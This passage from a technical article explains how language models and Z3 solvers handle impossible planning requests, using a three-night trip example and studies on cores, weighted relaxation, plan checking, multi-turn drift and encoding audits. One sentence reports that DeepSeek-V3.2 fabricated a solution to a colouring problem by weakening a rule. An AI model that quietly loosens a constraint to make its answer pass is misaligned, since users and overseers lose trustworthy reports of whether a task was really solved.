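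- Take the one-stop flight and keep everything else, for $760.
- Keep the non-stop flight and the four-star hotel, but pay $970 and arrive at 14:00.
- Keep the non-stop flight and the budget, but stay in the three-star hotel and arrive at 14:00, for $790.

The first option shows that the budget doesn't have to rise. But the options don't specify what new value a constraint should get, so they would not have prevented the mistake with station 3.

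*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) applies cores and correction sets to the goals of a multi-step plan. Testing each set of goals requires solving a whole planning problem, so listing every core and correction set can take much longer than it does for four possible trips.

A loop that works through one core at a time can also check at the end whether it dropped any wishes needlessly. It restores each dropped wish in turn and keeps it if a plan still exists. In the example, one solver call would be enough to restore the $900 limit.

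A complete list of correction sets can also be too long to show. For the traveller with 20 sights and time for nine, each of the 167,960 possible groups of 11 sights is a minimal correction set. The program then needs a way to rank the wishes.

### Weights and slack

One option is to give each wish a weight and have the solver minimise the total weight of the wishes it breaks. This is called weighted MaxSAT, or MaxSMT when the constraints include arithmetic. The weighted constraints are *soft*, while the others are *hard* and must hold in every plan. If b1 is 1 when the plan breaks C1 and 0 when it doesn't, and so on for the others, the solver satisfies the hard constraints and minimises

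w1 × b1 + w2 × b2 + w3 × b3 + w4 × b4 + w5 × b5

In Z3, the variables and background facts stay as they were, and the wishes become soft constraints:

```python
o = Optimize()
o.add(arrival == If(nonstop, 14, 11))
o.add(total == If(nonstop, 520, 310) + 3 * If(fourstar, 150, 90))

o.add_soft(total <= 900, 5)
o.add_soft(nonstop, 6)
o.add_soft(fourstar, 3)
o.add_soft(museum, 1)
o.add_soft(arrival <= 12, 2)
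```

With these weights, giving up the non-stop flight adds a penalty of 6 points. Keeping it with the four-star hotel breaks the budget and the arrival time, for a penalty of 5 + 2 = 7 points. Keeping it with the three-star hotel breaks the hotel preference and the arrival time, for a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5 points. This is the lowest penalty, so the solver returns that trip, which costs $790. If the non-stop flight had a weight of 4 instead of 6, the solver would return the one-stop flight with the four-star hotel.

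If all the weights are positive, the wishes that the best plan breaks form a minimal correction set, because breaking another wish needlessly would add to the total weight. The solver can therefore find the best correction set without listing the others.

Weights treat each wish as all or nothing. A trip for $901 and a trip for $2,000 break C1 equally. A *slack variable* solves this by measuring how far a plan exceeds a limit. The budget constraint becomes `total <= 900 + x`, where x is at least 0, and each dollar of x adds to the penalty. Suppose the traveller counts each dollar over the limit as one point, each hour after noon as 20, the loss of a star as 60 and a stop on the way as 150:

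| Trip | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, four-star, $970 | 70 for the budget, 40 for arriving two hours late | 110 |
| Non-stop, three-star, $790 | 60 for the hotel, 40 for arriving two hours late | 100 |
| One-stop, four-star, $760 | 150 for the stop | 150 |

The three-star hotel wins by ten points. If the fourth star were worth 75 points instead of 60, the $970 trip would win, and few people could say which number is right for them. The penalty also doesn't count savings, so the one-stop trip gets no credit for leaving $140 of the budget unspent.

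A second-best substitute may also be acceptable. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), the user gives each substitute a penalty. In one example, the user wants bread and ice cream from the supermarket. If that is impossible, getting the bread from a bakery has a penalty of 5, getting the ice cream from the nearest shop has a penalty of 7, and going without ice cream has a penalty of 12. The list doesn't include going without bread, so the task remains impossible if neither the supermarket nor the bakery has any.

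### Letting the model choose only the kind of change

Somebody still has to decide which constraints may have slack. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a language model for part of that decision in a drone navigation system. The system translates the operator's instruction into a formula in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "reach the goal within 20 seconds", and an optimiser looks for a flight path that satisfies it. If none exists, the optimiser returns an irreducible infeasible subsystem, the equivalent of the minimal core described in the previous section. The system then traces the conflict to parts of the formula.

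For each conflicting part, the language model chooses whether to allow more time or loosen the condition itself, for example by enlarging the region the drone has to reach. The optimiser sets the amount of slack, with a penalty to keep it small. It then solves the problem again with the new limit in the formula, so the final path satisfies the repaired instruction exactly. The model is never given the option to relax obstacle avoidance or no-fly zones, so a poor choice could delay the drone or change its task but couldn't remove those safety rules.

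In the published example, a drone has to reach its goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle is in the way and the drone can fly no faster than 5 metres per second. The model selects the deadline as the constraint to relax, and the optimiser extends it to 30 seconds. The optimiser also accounts for safety margins and control effort, so 30 seconds may not be the shortest deadline that would work. Ping and colleagues report only this one simulated repair and no success rate, so there is little evidence for the method.

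The same division of labour would suit the trip. The model could choose between a higher budget and a cheaper hotel, and the solver would calculate that a non-stop flight and the four-star hotel cost at least $970. If the model chose the amount itself, it might suggest $950, which would lead to another failed round, or $1,200, which is more than necessary. Rules that the traveller can't waive, such as the minimum time for changing planes, would remain hard constraints.

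### Offering several trade-offs

Weights and slack normally lead to a single plan. In *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) criticise existing repair methods for returning only one plan and for minimising changes to the constraints without considering the length of the resulting routes. Their system, MOID, returns several delivery plans that differ in route length and in how badly they break the constraints.

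MOID keeps up to ten candidate plans and repeatedly changes them, looking for *Pareto-optimal* ones. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. A language model writes a function that calculates how far the limits would have to move to allow each plan. The user can then choose a plan or revise the request.

On the three-night trip, the two measures could be the price and the number of broken wishes. The Pareto-optimal trips are then the one-stop flight with the four-star hotel, which costs $760 and breaks one wish, and the same flight with the three-star hotel, which costs $580 and breaks two. The minimal correction sets don't include the $580 trip, because giving up the fourth star is unnecessary, but some travellers would gladly do it to save $180. Neither non-stop trip is Pareto-optimal, since both cost more than $760 and break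 two wishes, so a traveller who hates changing planes would not see the options they care about most. Counting broken wishes treats them all as equally important, so this method also makes an assumption about priorities.

In experiments on 50 types of infeasible routing problem, MOID scored higher than two other systems on measures of how well a set of plans covers the trade-off between route length and broken constraints. The other systems each aim for a single repair, so they were bound to do poorly on these measures. The experiments did not test whether people found the suggestions useful, and some of the requests were strange, such as one that limits the load on each route to 0 units. MOID's search is approximate and can't prove that a request is impossible, so a solver should check that before anyone is asked to give something up.

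### Who should set the priorities?

A program can ask the user what matters most, infer it from the conversation, or use values its designer chose. In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) tested how well small language models infer buyers' priorities when they search a car catalogue. GPT-5 wrote a short description of each buyer that implied how much each wish mattered. No car matched the full request, so the agent had to ask about the buyer's wishes and then drop at least one.

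In one setting, a buyer had four wishes, and only one of them could be dropped to produce a match. A baseline modelled on the core-based planner of Hao and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B, dropped the buyer's least important wish in 14.6% of cases. When the model instead assigned weights after reading the whole conversation, it did so in 65.9%. But the solver could find the right wish without knowing anything about the buyer, by trying to drop each of the four, so this result doesn't show that it needs weights here.

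The setting where dropping any one of four wishes leads to a match tests priorities better, and a random choice there would be right 25% of the time. With Qwen3-8B, the core-based baseline was right 10% of the time, and the best weighting method, which judged each wish from the buyer's answer about it, was right 55% of the time. Kurmaz suggests that the baseline tends to change what is easy to change, which may not be what the buyer values least. Larger models would probably do better than 55%, but a system has little reason to guess when it can ask the buyer.

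Current models can do much of the remaining work. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing an apartment, where the right response could be to act, ask a question or relax a constraint. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests. At first, none of its repairs passed the full check because every answer lacked the final choice in the required field, a requirement the prompts had not made clear. When the prompts spelled out what an answer had to contain, the share of fully correct answers across all the tasks rose from 50.79% to 94.40%. The tasks also supplied the priorities, since the right repair was the permitted one with the lowest penalty, but travellers rarely provide a list of permitted changes with a penalty for each.

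Asking too many questions is also a problem. Under the original prompts, 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 wrong decisions were on tasks where it should have acted without asking. A sensible rule is to ask only when the answer could change the plan. If the traveller has already said that arriving by noon is essential, the only minimal correction set left is {C2}. The program then needs the traveller's consent to the one-stop flight, but it doesn't need to ask how much a hotel star is worth.

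When several options remain, most people would probably find it easier to choose between two or three complete trips with prices than to assign weights. Offering complete trips also makes a hidden default less likely to determine the result. For example, a booking site that earns a commission on the total price has a reason to suggest a higher budget first.

The designer should decide which legal and safety rules are hard, but users need to be able to add their own hard constraints. For example, a program may treat a wheelchair-accessible room as just another room type to be traded against price, even though the traveller may be unable to use any other room.

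An agent that books trips while the traveller is asleep can't ask which constraint to relax, so it needs limits in advance. The traveller might allow it to spend up to $50 more and accept a three-star hotel, but not to change the flight or arrive after noon. On this trip no plan fits those limits, because the non-stop flight lands at 14:00. The agent should book nothing and send the traveller the three options.

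## What changes when the model writes the plan and the solver only checks it?

In most of the systems described so far, a language model writes the encoding and the solver builds the plan from it. Other systems have the model write the itinerary and use the solver only to check it. If the itinerary fails, the model revises it and the constraints stay the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated a solution to the colouring problem by weakening a rule, which it couldn't do here because the model edits only the itinerary. If the request is impossible, the solver rejects one itinerary after another until the attempts run out.

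Even when the constraints are already a formula and a solver could find a plan itself, there are reasons to let the model write the plan. Checking a finished plan usually takes far less computation than finding one. The checker also may not be a solver. A booking site's price calculator, for example, can test a plan but can't search for one. A model may also take account of things that nobody wrote down as constraints, such as a sensible order for the sights. And sometimes the traveller already has a plan and wants to keep most of it.

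### Checking a plan by assertion

Suppose the traveller no longer insists on a non-stop flight. The remaining constraints are the $900 limit (C1), the four stars (C3), the museum (C4) and arrival by noon (C5), and the one-stop flight with the four-star hotel meets all four for $760. The model instead proposes the non-stop flight, the four-star hotel and the museum. To check this plan, the program keeps the background facts and the four tracked constraints, and adds the plan's choices as assumptions:

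```python
print(s.check())                            # sat
print(s.check(nonstop, fourstar, museum))   # unsat
print(s.unsat_core())
```

The first line tests the request without any plan. The request is satisfiable, so its constraints have no unsatisfiable core. A conflict appears only when the second line adds the plan, and the core then contains choices as well as constraints. Z3 might return `nonstop` and `C5`, which means the non-stop flight breaks the noon limit. It might instead return `nonstop`, `fourstar` and `C1`, which means the flight and the hotel together break the budget.

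A single core may show only one of these problems. To list every broken constraint, the program can test the plan with one constraint at a time:

| Constraint tested with the plan | Solver's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1: at most $900 | unsatisfiable | The trip costs $970 |
| C3: four stars | satisfiable | |
| C4: museum | satisfiable | |
| C5: arrive by noon | unsatisfiable | The flight lands at 14:00 |

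This method needs a complete plan. If the model chooses the non-stop flight but no hotel, C1 and C3 both pass when checked separately, C1 because the three-star hotel is cheap enough and C3 because a four-star hotel exists, but no hotel satisfies both. If the plan leaves out the flight, the solver fills the gap with the one-stop flight and reports "satisfiable", although the model never chose that flight. The program should therefore check that the plan is complete before it calls the solver.

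The model may make a claim about many cases at once, such as that the four-star hotel fits the budget whichever flight the traveller takes. The program can use Z3 to search for a counterexample, which would be a trip that agrees with the background facts and includes the four-star hotel but costs more than $900. Here Z3 returns "satisfiable" with the non-stop flight and a total of $970, so the claim is false. A result of "unsatisfiable" would have proved that the claim always holds.

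### From blocks to travel plans

In *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023) used Z3 to check plans written by GPT-4 and older OpenAI models. They tested the method on the blocks world, a classic planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. They borrowed the method from program synthesis, where one procedure proposes a program and another looks for a case in which it fails.

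In one example with six blocks, GPT-4's fifth step picked up block b2 as if it were on the table, but b2 was still on top of b3. The model received the first five steps with the message that any plan starting this way is incorrect. Its next plan lifted b2 off b3 and passed the check. This feedback is more useful than rejecting the whole plan because it rules out every plan with the same opening.

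GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 problems with three blocks but only 2 of 20 with ten. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of blocks, so a loop that rules out one plan opening at a time depends on the model to propose a nearly correct plan.

GPT-4 also translated the rules of the blocks world into Z3 code, and some of the published code is wrong. The rule for putting a block down should require each block to stay as it was if it is not the one in the hand. The code has "and" in place of "if", so it requires every block to differ from the one in the hand, and no plan that puts down a block could pass. The successful runs presumably used a corrected version.

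*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of loop into a general design. The model proposes a plan, and a set of checkers called critics test its format, its hard constraints and sometimes its style. A controller combines their feedback into one prompt for the next attempt. If the critics are sound, every plan the system returns meets the constraints they test. The system finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a good one. In the blocks world, this kind of feedback raised success to 82% within 15 rounds.

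Kambhampati and colleagues object to using language models only as translators for solvers, since solvers restrict what a user can express and may take too long to search. Their results on travel planning, however, show how much is lost without the solver's search. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, tested the design on 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, and Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the test with newer models. Each request allowed up to ten rounds:

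| Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

The critics in these tests came from the benchmark's own scoring code, so any plan they accepted was correct by definition. The model failed a request only when it produced no acceptable plan in ten attempts. Hao and colleagues, who had the solver build the plan, got their 93.9% with a model older than GPT-4o, on a different set of requests from the same benchmark.

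In a separate run, if a critic rejected a hotel because of its room type, house rules or minimum stay, the program removed that hotel from the data in later prompts. This change to the loop raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%. The model no longer had to keep track of which hotels were unsuitable, so the program was in effect doing a small part of the search.

Better models make the loop more useful. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of block-stacking problems with three to five blocks without a checker, so the claim that language models can't plan was out of date within the year. On 110 harder problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6% alone and 98.2% with a checker. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview and probably need fewer rounds of checking.

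A checker alone helps less when no valid plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 impossible blocks problems. It recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A checker would reject all 54 plans without showing that the problems are impossible. If the checker is a solver with the whole request encoded, it makes sense to run `s.check()` without a plan, as in the example above, before asking the model for one.

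### How much should the feedback contain?

Gundawar and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on a calendar task, in which GPT-4o-mini had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. Telling the model only that its proposed time didn't work gave consistently worse results than listing every clash. Reporting just the first clash worked about as well as the full list, perhaps because a model that moves the meeting has to check everyone's calendar again anyway. But if a travel plan had both a budget problem and a late arrival, reporting only one could easily add a round of revision.

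The differences were much larger in the repair experiment in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. The paper's system, VERIMED, encodes 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in particular situations. In one, the dialysis fluid reaches 43°C while the machine is starting up, and the machine must disconnect the filter from the fluid, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm.

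The model marked each possible action as true or false. Z3 then looked for a state that agreed with the requirements and the situation but not with the answer. If no such state existed, the answer followed from the requirements and counted as correct. Otherwise the model had up to five more attempts, with one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Correct at first | Correct at the end |
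|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| Bare rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The broken requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The broken requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

The model corrected 34 of its 35 wrong answers when it was given counterexamples, but only 3 of 30 when it was just told that its answer was wrong. The low scores without specific feedback are partly due to running the model at temperature 0, which makes its answers to the same prompt nearly identical, so trying again without new information had little chance of working.

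Besides the counterexample itself, the counterexample prompt listed the points on which the solver's state conflicted with the model's answer. Each action is either true or false, so telling the model that "alarm: false" is in conflict nearly tells it that the answer is "true". Much of the jump from 80.0% to 98.5% may therefore have come from the solver supplying the correction. The improvement is still useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the requirements better. For a trip, a counterexample would usually leave the model more to work out. A total of $970 shows that the plan is too expensive, but the model still has to choose between changing the flight and changing the hotel.

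The same solver and encoding supplied both the feedback and the score, so the 98.5% measures how often the final answer agreed with VERIMED's formulas. If one of those formulas misstated a requirement, the feedback would push the model towards a wrong answer, which the solver would then score as correct. Scoring the final answers against the benchmark's human-reviewed reference answers would be a simple way to check for this.

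### Letting the user decide how strict a rule is

A list of broken rules can also go to the user, who may decide that one doesn't matter. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool based on this idea. GPT-4 writes a plan and separately extracts rules from the user's request. The tool translates the rules into temporal logic, then back into English so that the user can confirm or correct them. Each confirmed rule has a slider that sets its strictness, from optional to compulsory.

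VeriPlan checks the plan with a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, rather than an SMT solver. It reports any broken rules to the user and to GPT-4. If GPT-4 fails in all three of its attempts, the tool suggests changing the rules or their strictness. In the main example, a family counsellor has to escort relatives to a meeting room one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together. After several plans fail, the counsellor decides that two of the relatives could probably walk together and sets the strictness of the one-at-a-time rule to 50%.

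Unlike the penalties in the previous section, a stricter slider setting in VeriPlan makes a rule more likely to be tested. A plan that breaks a compulsory rule fails, but VeriPlan tests only a random sample of the other rules in each check. A rule at 50% may therefore be skipped in one round and tested in the next, so the same plan could get different reports. For a trip, it would be more predictable to check every rule each time and use the slider only to decide whether a broken rule rejects the plan or adds a warning.

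Twelve people tried VeriPlan in full and with some parts removed. They rated its plans and usability higher with the checking and control features than without them. The ratings measured people's impressions, so they don't show how many plans were correct. GPT-4 also translates its own plan into the model checker's language. If the translation differs from the plan on the screen, the tool may approve a plan that the user never saw.

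### Plans that break earlier promises

Travellers often add requirements during a conversation. They may ask to arrive by noon in the first message and to visit a museum three messages later. The assistant can record these constraints, and the solver can confirm after each message that they don't conflict. But the assistant may still propose the non-stop flight, which lands at 14:00. A system that checks only whether the recorded constraints are consistent won't detect that the plan violates one of them.

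Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, calls this error "satisfiable drift" and measures it with a benchmark called Drift-Bench. The test set has 816 logic, scheduling and seating problems. Each runs for four to ten turns. Every turn adds one to three constraints, and the model has to give a complete solution each time. In one seating problem, the first turn puts Karen in seat 3. By the fourth turn, after several rules about who may sit next to whom, the model has moved her to seat 4.

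Kawada compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning, a written record of the constraints, and a repair loop called MUS-Repair, named after minimal unsatisfiable subsets, or minimal cores. The loop checks both the record and the answer, and allows up to two repairs per turn. It was the best method for all four models:

| Model | Best accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair | Share of remaining errors that were drift |
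|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gains range from 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points, but minimal cores can't have caused most of them. The loop sends the model a core only when the record itself is unsatisfiable. That happened 212 times with Qwen3-32B but at most four times with each of the other models, including twice with gpt-oss-20b, which gained the most. Nearly all the improvement must have come from checking the answer and letting the model try again. The other methods didn't allow retries, and Kawada didn't test a loop that retried without cores.

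When an answer broke a consistent record, the feedback reported a conflict but didn't identify the broken constraints. Few of these repairs worked. Afterwards, 4.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 33.3% of gpt-oss-20b's were correct. Kawada proposes listing the broken constraints in future feedback, using essentially the one-at-a-time test from the start of this section. VERIMED's results suggest that this would help.

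Every problem in Drift-Bench has a solution at every turn, so the user's constraints never conflict, and an unsatisfiable record always means that the model extracted a constraint incorrectly. When the record is satisfiable, the solver could also produce an answer that meets it, which would eliminate drift without a repair prompt. The remaining errors would come from constraints that the record misstated or left out. Drift-Bench doesn't include this option, though it is the obvious one for problems that are so easy to encode for a solver.

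Accuracy fell sharply as the constraints built up. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b went from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. Kawada describes the models as forgetting their earlier commitments and argues that the fall is steeper than a fixed risk of error per constraint would produce. But a rough calculation suggests that a fixed risk explains most of it. If the constraints from each turn had an independent 7% chance of being broken, a ten-turn answer would satisfy all of them 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). The remaining gap of about 8 percentage points could come from forgetting or from the greater difficulty of satisfying many constraints at once. All four models are open-weight and now well behind the best, so the percentages are probably out of date.

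### Answers that contradict each other

A model can also contradict itself across separate questions. Suppose the traveller asks whether the planned trip arrives by noon, then whether the flight is non-stop, and the model answers yes to both. Each answer could be true of some trip, but no single trip can satisfy both. The answers go into the formula, so the solver can return a core made up of the two.

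*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested this with 390 "case files", each a set of facts and rules with several related questions. The model had to label each statement "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". A set of answers counted as consistent if they could all be true together with the facts in the file. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of consistent sets rose from 56% to 94% when a solver checked each answer and the model repaired conflicts.

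Salla and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, averaging over five models:

| Method | Consistent sets | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No solver | 52% | 77% |
| Check, and change a conflicting answer to "unknown" | 84% | 78% |
| Check and retry, without a core | 88% | 79% |
| Check and retry, with a core | 91% | 81% |

The check alone produced most of the improvement in consistency. The unsatisfiable core added only three points, although it is a prominent part of the method. Accuracy rose much less than consistency, because answers can agree with one another and still be wrong.

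A model can also stay consistent by answering "unknown", which adds nothing to the formula. If it gave that answer to every question, it would never contradict itself. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed almost constant, at 16% to 19% in the two models they show, so their gains don't seem to come from giving that answer more often. The method in the table's second row reached only 84%, which is harder to explain, because withdrawing every conflicting answer should in principle keep all the sets consistent. Solver timeouts and mistakes in turning answers into formulas may account for the rest.

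In travel planning, the correct fix is often to change an answer the traveller has already relied on. Salla and colleagues' method revises the latest answer first and withdraws earlier ones only if necessary. This keeps the conversation stable, but the earlier answer may be wrong. If the model wrongly promised arrival by noon and the traveller booked a lunch because of it, the assistant should openly correct the promise rather than adjust its next answer to fit.

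### Changing an accepted plan as little as possible

Once a traveller has accepted a plan, a valid replacement isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose the traveller's only firm constraint is the $900 limit, and they have accepted the one-stop flight, the four-star hotel and the museum. The four-star hotel then cancels. Switching to the three-star hotel lowers the cost to $580, and taking the non-stop flight as well would bring it to $790. A solver that starts again from the constraints may return either trip, with or without the museum, because the encoding doesn't refer to the old plan.

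Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three ways of revising travel plans after cancelled flights, unavailable hotels and closed attractions:

- **Full replanning** uses one call to a language model to extract the requirements, and Z3 then builds a new plan from a fixed encoding. It ignores the accepted plan.
- **Hierarchical repair**, with a program called IPyHOPPER, breaks the trip into tasks and smaller subtasks. It replaces the part that failed and moves up to a larger part only if that doesn't work. It uses no language model.
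- **Local editing** has a language model add, replace or delete individual items in the accepted plan. It gets a limited number of corrections.

The tests covered 500 cases with one disruption, of which 125 had no valid repair, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once. These are the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model where a method needed one:

| | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
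|---|---|---|---|
| **One disruption:** success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Average number of changes | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the old plan kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| **Several disruptions:** success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Average number of changes | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of the old plan kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

For a single disruption, full replanning and hierarchical repair succeeded almost equally often, but replanning changed more than six items on average where one was enough. On the 346 cases that both methods repaired, replanning averaged 6.8 changes and hierarchical repair 1.0, so the difference isn't due to replanning solving harder cases that needed more changes. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded slightly more often, and hierarchical repair reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases.

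Local editing made few changes, but it needed far more text from the language model. In cases with several disruptions, it used about 68,000 tokens on average, compared with 1,600 for replanning. Its success also depended on the model, with DeepSeek V4 Flash repairing 75.5% of those cases and Gemini 67.0%. The methods differed in their feedback, limits and available options as well as in how much of the plan they revised, so Yuan and colleagues caution against attributing the results to the general approach alone.

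The large number of changes under full replanning is not a weakness of solvers in general. Yuan and colleagues' Z3 program had no instruction to stay close to the old plan. They define the ideal revision as the valid plan with the fewest changes, which for an accepted plan P is

minimise d(P, X) over all plans X that meet the constraints,

where d counts the changed items. None of the three methods guarantees this result. In Z3, it takes one soft constraint for each earlier choice that is still possible:

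```python
o = Optimize()
o.add(total == If(nonstop, 520, 310) + 3 * If(fourstar, 150, 90))
o.add(total <= 900)
o.add(Not(fourstar))        # the four-star hotel is no longer available

o.add_soft(Not(nonstop))    # keep the one-stop flight
o.add_soft(museum)          # keep the museum visit
```

The solver now keeps the flight and the museum, changes only the hotel and returns the $580 trip. It also proves that no valid plan makes fewer changes.

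Counting changes gives each one the same weight, but cancelling a non-refundable flight is usually much worse than moving a museum visit to another day. Weights on the soft constraints can reflect cancellation fees, which the program can look up, but not reasons that only the traveller knows, such as a friend on the same flight.

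## Which translation errors does the solver miss, and how can they be found?

The solver's proofs cover only what the encoding contains. Suppose the traveller asks for a non-stop flight (C2), a museum visit (C4) and arrival by noon (C5), all for at most $900 (C1), and doesn't mind which hotel. The request is impossible because the non-stop flight lands at 14:00. If the model leaves C5 out of the encoding, the solver reports "satisfiable" and returns the non-stop flight, the three-star hotel and the museum for $790. This plan appears valid, but the traveller would arrive two hours late.

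An encoding that allows plans the request forbids is *under-constrained*. This error produces no core for a repair loop to use, because a solver returns a core only when constraints conflict, and leaving out a constraint can remove a conflict but never create one. An over-constrained encoding, such as one with an invented four-star rule, will sometimes be unsatisfiable, which prompts someone to look at it.

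The plan may not reveal the omission either. If the traveller doesn't need a non-stop flight, the solver can choose either flight and may happen to return the one that lands at 11:00. The encoding then seems to work until a later change makes the solver choose the other one.

In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, 82.3% of the wrong translations across logic, constraint and planning problems ran without an error, including most of the wrong logic translations and all 187 of the wrong planning translations. Only some of these encodings were under-constrained, so 82.3% is an upper limit for that kind of mistake.

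A matching solver verdict doesn't prove that an encoding is correct, so *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) uses a language model trained to estimate whether the encoding is equivalent to a correct one, given only the problem and the encoding. Other methods rely more on the solver.

### What a solver can test

A solver can't compare a formula with an English sentence, but it can answer questions about the formula. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* sets out several such tests for VERIMED, the dialysis system from the previous section. Most of its rules have the form "if p, then q". With B for the background facts, the tests are:

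| Test | What the solver checks | Result that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | B and all the rules | Unsatisfiable: the rules conflict |
| Vacuity | B and p | Unsatisfiable: the rule never applies |
| Violability | B and p and not q | Unsatisfiable: nothing can break the rule |
| Redundancy | B and all the other rules and p and not q | Unsatisfiable: the other rules already enforce this one |
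| Equivalence of two translations, r and r′ | B and r and not r′, then B and r′ and not r | Satisfiable either time: one allows a state that the other forbids |

A rule without a condition, such as "arrive by noon", has no vacuity test, and "p and not q" becomes simply "not r".

Suppose the airline lists the non-stop arrival as "2 pm" and the model records the hour as 2 instead of 14. Both flights then appear to land by noon, so the violability test finds no trip that breaks C5 and flags the constraint. If the encoding also had a rule that a landing after 13:00 requires a late check-in, the vacuity test would flag that rule, because no flight would appear to land that late.

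A flag doesn't always indicate an error. If C5 is in the encoding, the traveller has to take the one-stop flight, which costs at most $760 with a hotel. The $900 limit is then redundant, but it belongs in the encoding because the traveller asked for it.

The first four tests all miss the forgotten C5 in the opening example, because the remaining constraints C1, C2 and C4 are consistent, a trip could break any of them, and none follows from the other two. An equivalence test against a second translation that includes C5 would find the problem. The solver would look for a trip that the first translation allows and the second forbids, and return the $790 trip that lands at 14:00. Both translations must use the same variables, so VERIMED puts a fixed list of 85 typed variables into every prompt.

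### Sixty-four rules for a dialysis machine

VERIMED's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated all 64 dialysis requirements into a working encoding on its first attempt. The rules were consistent, every condition could occur, and every rule could be broken. Two rules were redundant.

One of the two redundant rules requires the machine to divert the dialysis fluid away from the filter when the fluid's conductivity leaves the permitted range. Another requirement is that conductivity "must be within" 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm. The encoding assumes that conductivity is always in that range, which excludes the states where the safety rule would apply. A requirement about pressure limits makes the other rule, a low-pressure alarm, redundant in the same way.

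The paper leaves it to an engineer to decide whether either pair is a mistake. It probably is, since a permitted range is normally a target that a machine can miss. Besides the redundancy, the encoding would confirm any claim about what the machine must do when conductivity is too high, because it rules out every state that could serve as a counterexample.

To test how well the equivalence test detects errors, the researchers made 256 altered requirements, four for each original, based on faults that the US Food and Drug Administration had recorded for dialysis machines. The test distinguished 249 of them (97.3%) from the originals. Four of the seven misses were altered limits. These results show that the test is sensitive, but each comparison used an original encoding that the researchers already trusted, and a new travel request has no such encoding.

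In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote each of the 64 requirements to include a plausible safety defect, and the model translated the altered text. For example, one original rule requires the machine to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm if the fluid falls below 33°C, and its altered version requires the opposite. Checking for consistency caught none of the defects, because all 64 altered sets of rules were still consistent. Comparing them with the originals caught 63 of the 64.

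### Translating the same sentence several times

When there is no trusted encoding, VERIMED has the model translate each requirement five times and compares the results. Its example is the requirement that the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C", which can produce three different formulas:

```
r1:  33 <  t  and  t <  40
r2:  33 <= t  and  t <= 40
r3:  33 <  t  and  t <= 40
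```

The solver finds that r2 allows 33°C but r3 doesn't, and that r3 allows 40°C but r1 doesn't. The model receives these two temperatures and rewrites the requirement as "within 33 to 40°C inclusive". The system repeats the process until all the translations agree, then shows the new wording to a person.

This test flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguous, and after rewriting, all 12 had a single reading. Some of the published counts are odd. For example, one requirement is listed with 14 different readings, although five translations can have at most five. The researchers may have counted separate assertions within a translation. If so, the test could have flagged some requirements because of how the model split them up, rather than because they were ambiguous.

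Agreement after rewriting also doesn't show that the model's rewrite has the right meaning. One of the 12 requirements is that a pump delivers an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The model rewrote this as "at exactly the set rate", which drops the option of a set volume. All five translations of the new sentence agree, but it requires different behavior from the pump. A person has to catch this error, which is easier with the two versions side by side.

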